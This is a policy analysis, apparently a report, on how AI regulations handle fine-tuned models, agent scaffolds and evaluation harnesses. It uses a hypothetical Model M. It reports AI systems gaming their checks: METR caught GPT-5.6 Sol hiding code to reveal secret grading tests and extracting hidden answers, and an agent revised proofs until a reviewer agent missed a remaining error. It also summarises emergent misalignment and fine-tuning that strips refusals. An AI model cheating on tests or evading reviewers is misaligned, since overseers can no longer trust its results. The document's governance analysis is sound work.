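California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. The Commission instead compares the amount of training a modifier adds with the amount used for the original model.

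M was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian line. Developer A would cross the line by adding more than 7×10^25 FLOP of training, or 58 trillion tokens, which is more than twice as many as M was originally trained on. A wouldn't need to find all of that text. Developers have been using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates most of its own training material.

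SB 53 is harder to apply if another company does the extra training. If company C added 8×10^25 FLOP to M, the total would exceed 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold, and C didn't do the first 3×10^25 FLOP of training. C could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, and A could argue that it never trained a frontier model.

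Once a model counts as a frontier model, SB 53 has a rule about later changes that the EU guidelines lack. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers, identified by revenue, to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. One developer might count extra compute while another looks at test scores, but the public can read which method each has chosen.

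California's legislature had earlier passed a more detailed rule in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Under that bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Any other fine-tuned copy would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it didn't pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives, so someone would have been responsible for every version. Supporters of open models strongly opposed the rule on derivatives because it would have made developers responsible for what other people did with their weights.

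The table shows how much further training M would need to reach each rule's threshold. The last row treats M as if it were large enough for SB 1047 to cover.

| Rule | Further compute needed | Tokens at M's size | Multiple of the hospital variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 trillion | 42,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 2.8 trillion | 14,000 |
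| SB 53, training by A itself | 7×10^25 FLOP | 58 trillion | 290,000 |
| SB 1047, training by another company | 3×10^25 FLOP | 25 trillion | 125,000 |

New York's legislature was more worried about distillation. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's law. The June text is therefore a better guide to legislators' concerns than to companies' current duties.

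They had a point, because compute thresholds work badly for distillation. Suppose someone uses M to write 2 trillion tokens and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 1.2×10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes about 8×10^23. The European Commission counts both when it checks for systemic risk, but not the 3×10^25 FLOP used to train M. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, however much of M's dangerous knowledge the small model has absorbed. Under the June version of RAISE, the small model's origin would have mattered, but that wouldn't have helped here because M itself was too small.

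### How much a little training can change

All these rules assume that more compute changes a model more. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways since 2023 and found it much more accurate for a model's capabilities than for which requests it will carry out.

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

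Two controls make the result more convincing. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user requested it for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code itself. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was only about 6%, so the 20% figure reflects those eight questions more than ordinary use. But the model still refused many harmful requests, so a reviewer who tested only its refusals could easily have missed the problem.

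If each of the 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long, fine-tuning M in a similar experiment would take 3.6×10^18 FLOP. The Commission's threshold is nearly 3 million times higher.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect with different data, including bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters, and in one case they produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training only a tiny adapter. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their study in *Nature*, reporting rates of misaligned answers of up to 50% in some models.

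These experiments don't show that the hospital supplier's variant is misaligned. They used deliberately bad examples, while the variant's makers presumably chose good medical text. The damage can also be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers restored a misaligned model with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. But somebody has to notice the damage first. The supplier's 200 million tokens might include a few thousand bad answers, and reviewers couldn't detect them from its compute figure.

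Refusals can be even cheaper to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That is an old model, but the results for medical fine-tunes described earlier suggest that the problem persists in newer ones.

Adding dangerous skills seems to be harder. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the model stop refusing and used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they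 trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity they had it solve hacking challenges as an agent.

The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

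OpenAI made a serious effort with better training methods than most attackers have, so the result is evidence that a small group couldn't have taken that model far beyond o3 with ordinary fine-tuning. But OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to launch it, and the conclusion depended on which models were available for comparison in mid-2025. The result is also weak evidence about M, because a more capable starting model might need much less training to become dangerous, and attackers' methods improve after the weights are public.

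The original developer can influence how much training it takes to undo a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later fine-tuning on such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. A threshold based only on compute treats both this much fine-tuning and fine-tuning on ten examples as negligible, even though ten examples can be enough to unlock a dangerous ability that a model has already learned, while 300 million tokens can be too few to teach it one that it hasn't.

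### Measuring behaviour instead

An alternative is to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this. A regulator can test the original and modified models and compare their behaviour, or it can use proxies such as compute, the amount of data and the fine-tuning method to predict how much the behaviour has changed.

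Reviewers can compare two models directly by their overall profiles of abilities or by their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers is more sensitive. Two models might both score 70% on a medical exam but fail different questions, which would matter to a hospital that had built its procedures around the first model's mistakes.

Compute is one of several possible proxies in this scheme, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments to establish how well each predicts real changes in behaviour. They don't set a cut-off because they think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so the choice belongs to policymakers. They also set aside the question that matters most for M, which is when a modification gives a model systemic risk.

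A behavioural test is hard to use in practice because a company must run it before it knows whether the law applies. The hospital supplier would have to compare its variant with M across many subjects, choose which differences matter and defend the result, whereas it could work out a compute figure in an afternoon.

### Who should answer for small changes

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that a supplier can work out its position from a formula, without hiring a lawyer or a testing company. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies should find the basic compute criterion fairly easy to apply, and that many European businesses don't develop their own models. The number of potential modifiers is also very large. A threshold low enough to cover the hospital supplier would also cover people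 who fine-tune M to write in the style of their company newsletter, and the Commission would have to supervise them all.

Supporters can add that even when the model rules don't cover the supplier, a separate set of duties applies if its product is a high-risk AI system, however little compute it used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can become high-risk when someone repurposes it, and that whoever made the modification may then take on the provider's duties. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

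This is less reassuring because the rules are not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, and those for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, begin on 2 December 2027. Even then, a supplier that published only the fine-tuned weights, without a medical product around them, could fall outside both sets of rules.

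The argument about burdens is also weaker than it appears for ordinary models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that most modifiers need this limited paperwork for other purposes anyway. If so, the Commission could lower the threshold for ordinary models without doing small firms much harm. It can't do the same for M, because crossing the threshold there brings the full duties for systemic risk. Most of the difficulty comes from using one threshold to trigger two burdens of such different sizes.

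The European Commission also justifies its one-third threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that developer A can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should cover them in its own assessment of M. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. For example, nobody predicted emergent misalignment from the size of the dataset.

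A can't anticipate every variant of M, but it could train M to be as dangerous as possible in a few areas and measure the result, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss. This works best for capabilities, where there is a worst case to aim for. A wouldn't learn from it whether a medical fine-tune gives bad advice about drug doses.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that downstream developers can improve a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features, and so defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But downstream developers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical and bad for innovation. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which modifications people can make.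 Direct duties for downstream developers may also be justified, but only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In other cases, they suggest milder measures, such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

That seems right for models behind an online service, where A can screen the data that customers submit and test the result. It works less well for M, because A published the weights and can no longer restrict modifications. A could only have acted before release, by filtering the training data, testing the worst case or keeping the weights private. After release, only the modifiers can do anything about their own variants, so by the paper's test some of them are developers who might need direct regulation.

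A sensible rule for them would depend on what the modifier is doing and require less than the Commission's full set of duties. The hospital supplier could run a few hundred medical safety questions on M and on its variant, and publish both results with the weights. That would take far less work than a systemic-risk assessment and would probably have caught a jump like UltraMedical's. It wouldn't stop someone who deliberately removes M's refusals, because that person is unlikely to report the results, but the one-third criterion doesn't stop them either.

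## How scaffolds and tools change what a model can do, and who must review them

Company B built its agent without any training. It downloaded Model M, connected it to a browser and a code interpreter, and wrote the scaffold that runs them. Under the compute rules for fine-tuned models, B's contribution counts as zero, although its customers can do things with the agent that they couldn't do with M alone.

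By the estimate used earlier, running M takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 4×10^11 FLOP. An agent that processes a million tokens on one job therefore uses 4×10^17 FLOP, about one 75-millionth of the compute used to train M. Legal thresholds don't count this compute, because they cover only the work of making a model. M's official figure stays at 3×10^25 FLOP whether someone asks it one question or runs a thousand copies for a week.

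### Five ways to get more from fixed weights

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much this omission matters. They collected published results on techniques applied after a model's initial training and converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test alone and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the calculator's gain is 5. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The table gives one of their examples for each of five methods.

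| Method | What someone adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and selection | A trained checker that rates 100 solutions and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Longer reasoning | A prompt to think "step by step" | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Memory | Retrieval of stored text similar to the current text | Over 43 on one dataset, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
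| Tools | A calculator, a search engine, a calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Several agents | Copies of the model that share out the work and keep notes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their figures are lower bounds. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a set of tools beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain at more than 20-fold. Each gain also applies only to the kind of task tested, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Three of the five examples needed some extra training, but the largest amount was about a tenth of the European Commission's threshold for becoming a provider, which is one-third of the original model's training compute.

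Sampling works because a model's answers vary. If M solves a problem once in 20 attempts, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one correct answer. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the true figure would be lower. Somebody then has to pick out the right answer, which is hard for a maths proof but easy for a cyberattack, because the attacker can test whether each one gets in. The one-in-20 ability was already in the weights, and the user pays only for the extra attempts.

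Longer reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps and build on them. In 2023 users prompted models to do this, but developers now train models to do it and sell it as a setting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reproduces leaderboard results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at two such settings. The higher setting raised the model's score on a set of visual puzzles from 43.3% to 52.9%, and the cost per puzzle from $1.39 to $1.90. A model's training compute includes any training that taught it to reason, but not how long a user lets it reason.

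A scaffold gives an agent memory by saving notes and files and putting the relevant ones back into the prompt, so the agent can continue a job too long for a single prompt. This requires little beyond storage and longer prompts. Whatever the agent learns is stored in those notes and files, and the model's weights don't change.

Tools do work that a model does badly. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about geometric tilings that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve by theory alone. An agent built on the same model rewrote the question as a logic puzzle and solved it with standard software. Other people had already written that software, and no count of Gemini's training compute includes their work.

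Using several agents combines the other four methods. Copies of a model get different instructions, so one writes a proof, another looks for errors and a third searches the literature. Each copy adds to the cost, and all of them have the same weights.

### Two systems and the models inside them

Johan Land, an independent researcher, wrote a paper on a system he built around models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In this test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, 21 of them from GPT-5.2. To produce a candidate, a model reads the grids as text, looks at a picture of them, or writes a program to transform them. If the early candidates agree, the system stops. On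 harder puzzles, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning and nominate two answers, and the system submits the two with the most support.

The ARC Prize organisation ran the system on puzzles that Land had never seen and announced the result in February 2026. It scored 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.40. Land also cites a 54.0% score for "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro, but that leaderboard entry is for Poetiq's refinement system, which was built on Gemini. The scaffold scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2, the best of its component models with a separate score, at about 20 times the price. Land attributes part of the price to failed calls to OpenAI's servers. His own run on public puzzles cost half as much.

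This comparison changes several things at once, including the mix of models, the number of attempts and the format of the puzzles. Land also tested one part of the scaffold, the judges, separately. Given the same candidates on the public puzzles, the judges got seven more of the 167 answers right than a majority vote did, a gain of about four percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from having many varied candidates to choose from.

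The official run also tested a slightly different system from the one Land designed. It used a privacy mode in which OpenAI disables tool calls, so the models had to write each program without running and correcting it. A reviewer who looked up the score by the system's name would miss this difference.

The agent that solved the tiling problem is Google's AI co-mathematician. A coordinating agent splits a research question into parallel lines of work and assigns them to other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the reports. In May 2026 Zheng and colleagues reported that the system had solved 23 of the 48 research-level maths problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Its score of 48% was a record at the time, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the test, and the system's developers didn't see the problems.

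The 29-point difference reflects more than better organisation. Epoch normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem, and one of its agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a more expensive reasoning system. Someone studying scaffold design would want to separate these effects, but someone reviewing the product needs the combined result because customers get the whole system.

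Scaffolds can also add faults. When one of the co-mathematician's agents can't repair an error in a proof, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewer agent can no longer find the error, even though it is still there. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare. Testing Gemini alone wouldn't reveal this fault, because it takes two agents to produce it.

### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

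Some old techniques, such as telling a model to think step by step, are unnecessary with current reasoning models. Land found that prescribed reasoning templates and repeated refinement made his results worse, because they pushed the models towards the same few ideas. He also expects stronger models to narrow the gap between a system like his and the best single model in it. He says that models released after he submitted his system in December 2025 have already begun to narrow that gap at a fraction of the cost.

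A reviewer still can't ignore the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough, so a stronger model may benefit more from a browser or from working with copies of itself. The co-mathematician more than doubled the score of a model newer than any of Land's, and solved three problems that no previously evaluated system had solved. Most likely, models now need less help with how to think but still benefit from more attempts, better tools and somewhere to keep notes.

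### When the agent builder becomes a provider

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface, so the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems both apply. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), written for the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, reaches the same conclusion. Developer A is therefore the provider of M, and B becomes the provider of the agent when it sells the agent under its own name.

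B's duties depend on what the agent is for. Since 2 August 2026 B has had transparency duties if the agent deals with people or generates content. The much heavier duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and will apply to B if the agent's intended purpose includes such a use. B can't rule that out with one line in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer doesn't help if the marketing promotes the excluded use, for example in a video of the agent sorting job applications.

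In *EU's draft high-risk AI guidelines*, the commentator p4sc4l reads the draft as closing a loophole B might try to use: splitting the agent into modules and claiming that none of them makes the decision. On this reading, the Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

The Act deals with B's customers in Article 25. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026, under which a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

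- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

CERRE, a think tank whose paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, gives an example of the third situation. A company connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it hasn't altered the system technically. The company's status is less clear if it buys the same chat system as an assistant for all its staff and someone in HR uses it to summarise CVs. If that made the company a provider, many ordinary customers would have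 to carry out a developer's duties.

High-risk systems undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A change to a system that is already high-risk is a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen in that assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE includes new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could qualify. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, but under general EU product guidance, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

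Suppose B sells its agent as a recruitment tool and later lets it analyse video interviews. That is probably a substantial modification if the original assessment covered only CVs, but it isn't one if B planned for video and assessed it from the start. B therefore has a reason to make its first assessment broad, which takes more work at the outset but saves B and its customers from repeating the process. CERRE leaves open whether replacing M with a newer model is also a substantial modification, though companies often swap the models in their products when a better one appears.

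Agents fit the third situation badly. Suppose a manager tells B's agent to clear a backlog of email, and the agent finds 200 job applications in the inbox and ranks them. Ranking applicants is high-risk work, but B didn't sell the agent for recruitment and the manager didn't ask for a ranking. CERRE says that this part of Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for further guidance. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

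High-risk duties are only some of B's legal obligations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists others that agent providers face under EU laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

### What the developer owes the agent builder

When a customer takes over as provider of a system under Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. A provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. B could use this exemption against the retailer that turns B's general agent into a recruitment tool. The retailer would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to B's test results.

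These rules cover changes to a system. M is a model, so A's obligations to B come from another paragraph of Article 25, on suppliers. If B's agent is high-risk, B and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers will give B. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so A would need an agreement with B even if it had released M under an open-source licence. It's hard to see how this would work, because A would have no list of the companies that had downloaded M.

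A also has duties that don't depend on B. The Act presumes that M poses systemic risk, so the Commission says A's risk management must take account of M's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, and the model's degree of autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

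A can try to foresee what M could do with tools by giving it a good scaffold and a browser and testing the result, but sampling alone takes many attempts to give a reassuring answer. If an attacker will make 50 attempts at a harmful task, and A wants to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is no more than 5%, A needs about 2,900 independent attempts with no successes. If each attempt takes an agent several hours, A won't run that many for every dangerous task, and attackers may make more than 50 attempts.

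Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer. A developer would put protective measures in place before its model reached the level of capability considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements by other people. The two systems above suggest how wide the buffer might need to be. If A treated 50% on a test of hacking skills as the danger level, a gain like Land's would raise M from 30% to that level, and a gain like the co-mathematician's would raise it from 21%. These numbers are only illustrations, since gains on puzzles and maths may not carry over to hacking. But a buffer of two or three points would be too small, and A needs the buffer more than most developers do because it can't recall M's weights.

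### Who is able to review the agent

The case for making B responsible is that the agent doesn't exist until B has built it. Only B knows which websites its browser can open, whether the code interpreter can delete a customer's files, and what the agent does without asking. A can test M with typical tools, but it can't test a product that another company will design next year. Land's system is an extreme example because it combines models from three competing companies, none of which could have reviewed it by testing its own model.

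The reply is that B knows less about M than A does. A knows what went into the training data, what M could do before refusal training and which failures turned up in testing. It probably also has specialists in biology and cybersecurity whom B could never afford. With the weights, B can run any test it likes, but it still has to know which tests to run. If M succeeds at a dangerous task about once in 20 attempts, B could try it ten times, see no successes and ship a product that makes 50 attempts.

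Both arguments are right about different risks. A is better placed to measure the worst M could do, because that depends mainly on M's weights. Only B can check what the agent will do with a particular customer's files, which depends on B's tools and permissions. The difficulty arises when B's scaffold gets more out of M than A's test did. B could notice this if A published the scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts it used. If A had allowed ten attempts per task and B's product makes 29 and has a judge pick the best, B would know that A's results no longer cover its product. B could then test for dangerous abilities itself or ask A to do so. Few agent builders currently give any sign of having done this, as Staufer and colleagues' index showed.

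Singapore's guidance focuses on whoever uses the agent. The government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revised version in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says the framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. Compliance is voluntary, but the organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. A company that buys B's agent would therefore be expected to decide what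 the agent may access before deploying it, and couldn't rely on B's review instead.

This approach has an advantage when several agents or systems affect one another. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes the first system's estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The third system's alarms may now be badly set, because its vendor validated them against the old estimates, even though the update isn't a substantial modification and nobody has changed the third system.

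Each vendor could review its own product properly and still miss this. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes such cases from products like the co-mathematician, where one provider controls all the agents. Model developers may not be responsible for them either. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the EU's code of practice acknowledges risks that arise only between agents but doesn't settle whether model providers must address them. Only the hospital has access to all four systems. It could rerun a set of old patient records through the whole chain after every update, if the vendors tell it about updates in advance.

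## What an evaluation harness contributes to a test result

Company B can tell whether developer A's tests cover B's agent only if A reports more than a score. Suppose A announces that Model M solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. That score applies to one configuration, which includes the weights, scaffold, tools, budget, safeguards and the rule for deciding what counts as solved. Changing any of the others can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

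### One test run, step by step

Suppose A's test has 100 tasks. For each one, the evaluation harness starts a small simulated network, hides a string of characters on one of its machines and gives M written instructions to find it. The wording affects the result, because M may fail a task if it misinterprets the instructions.

A chooses which copy of M the harness connects to. It could be the released weights or an earlier checkpoint, set to reason briefly or at length, with A's output filter on or off. If the filter blocks M on 40 of the 100 tasks, M can't score above 60%, however good it is at hacking.

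A scaffold then runs the loop of prompts and tool calls described earlier. It determines which tools M can use and how much of its earlier work M sees at each step. The harness limits the tokens, hours and attempts M can use. If time runs out before M finds the string, M fails the task, even if it was one command away.

When M submits an answer, a grader compares it with the hidden string. Someone has to decide how to score a refusal, a crash, or a correct string that M found by reading the grader's files instead of breaking into the network. Finally, analysis code turns the passes and failures into the figure that A's managers read, which may involve much more than averaging them.

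ARC Prize uses "harness" in the looser sense mentioned earlier. Its two harnesses give a model the same games and differ mainly in how the scaffold handles memory.

### How GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from the day OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness.

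The Standard harness lets a model choose notes to carry through the game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the history when the conversation grows long (compaction). OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why these settings matter. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and read some of its attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and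 it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed the same pattern on private games.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
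| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's scores at the best and worst reasoning-effort settings are 45 points apart under the Standard harness but only three points apart under the Provider Adapter. A reviewer therefore can't adjust the score by a fixed amount for reasoning effort, because the effect of that setting depends on what the model can remember. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the history may account for much of the gain, although ARC Prize doesn't report separate results for the two features. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort. They cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared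 with $26,000 to $50,000 under the Standard harness.

The scoring rule also affects the result. ARC Prize scores a model on whether it finishes a level and on how few moves it needs compared with people who completed the same level. So the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set, by OpenAI's estimate, even though people can solve every game.

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that only the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That was still far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reports credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

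ARC Prize will keep reporting both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The second result is more useful to a safety reviewer. If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous skill and the danger level were 80%, the Standard result would have cleared Astra, even though customers could get it past 80% with ordinary product settings. An attacker would have no reason to choose the Standard setup, which scored lower and cost more.

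### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, which it measures or estimates. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a person two hours, though the model itself may take much more or less time.

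When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

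METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the two larger estimates extrapolate far beyond anything METR tested. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

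Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense if the reviewer wants to know whether the model does a job as instructed. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its skill. Counting cheats as successes overstates how well the model would do at work with no answer to steal. A cyber risk reviewer might want to report the cheating as a separate finding, because extracting hidden source code is close to what an attacker does.

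The two lower estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, since both count an undetected cheat as an honest success. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore get different values for all three estimates from the same weights.

METR concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the higher of OpenAI's two risk levels. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on figures from the company under review. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

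### A correction that changed scores without a new test

Changing the analysis code can change a result after testing ends. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although nobody had rerun the models.

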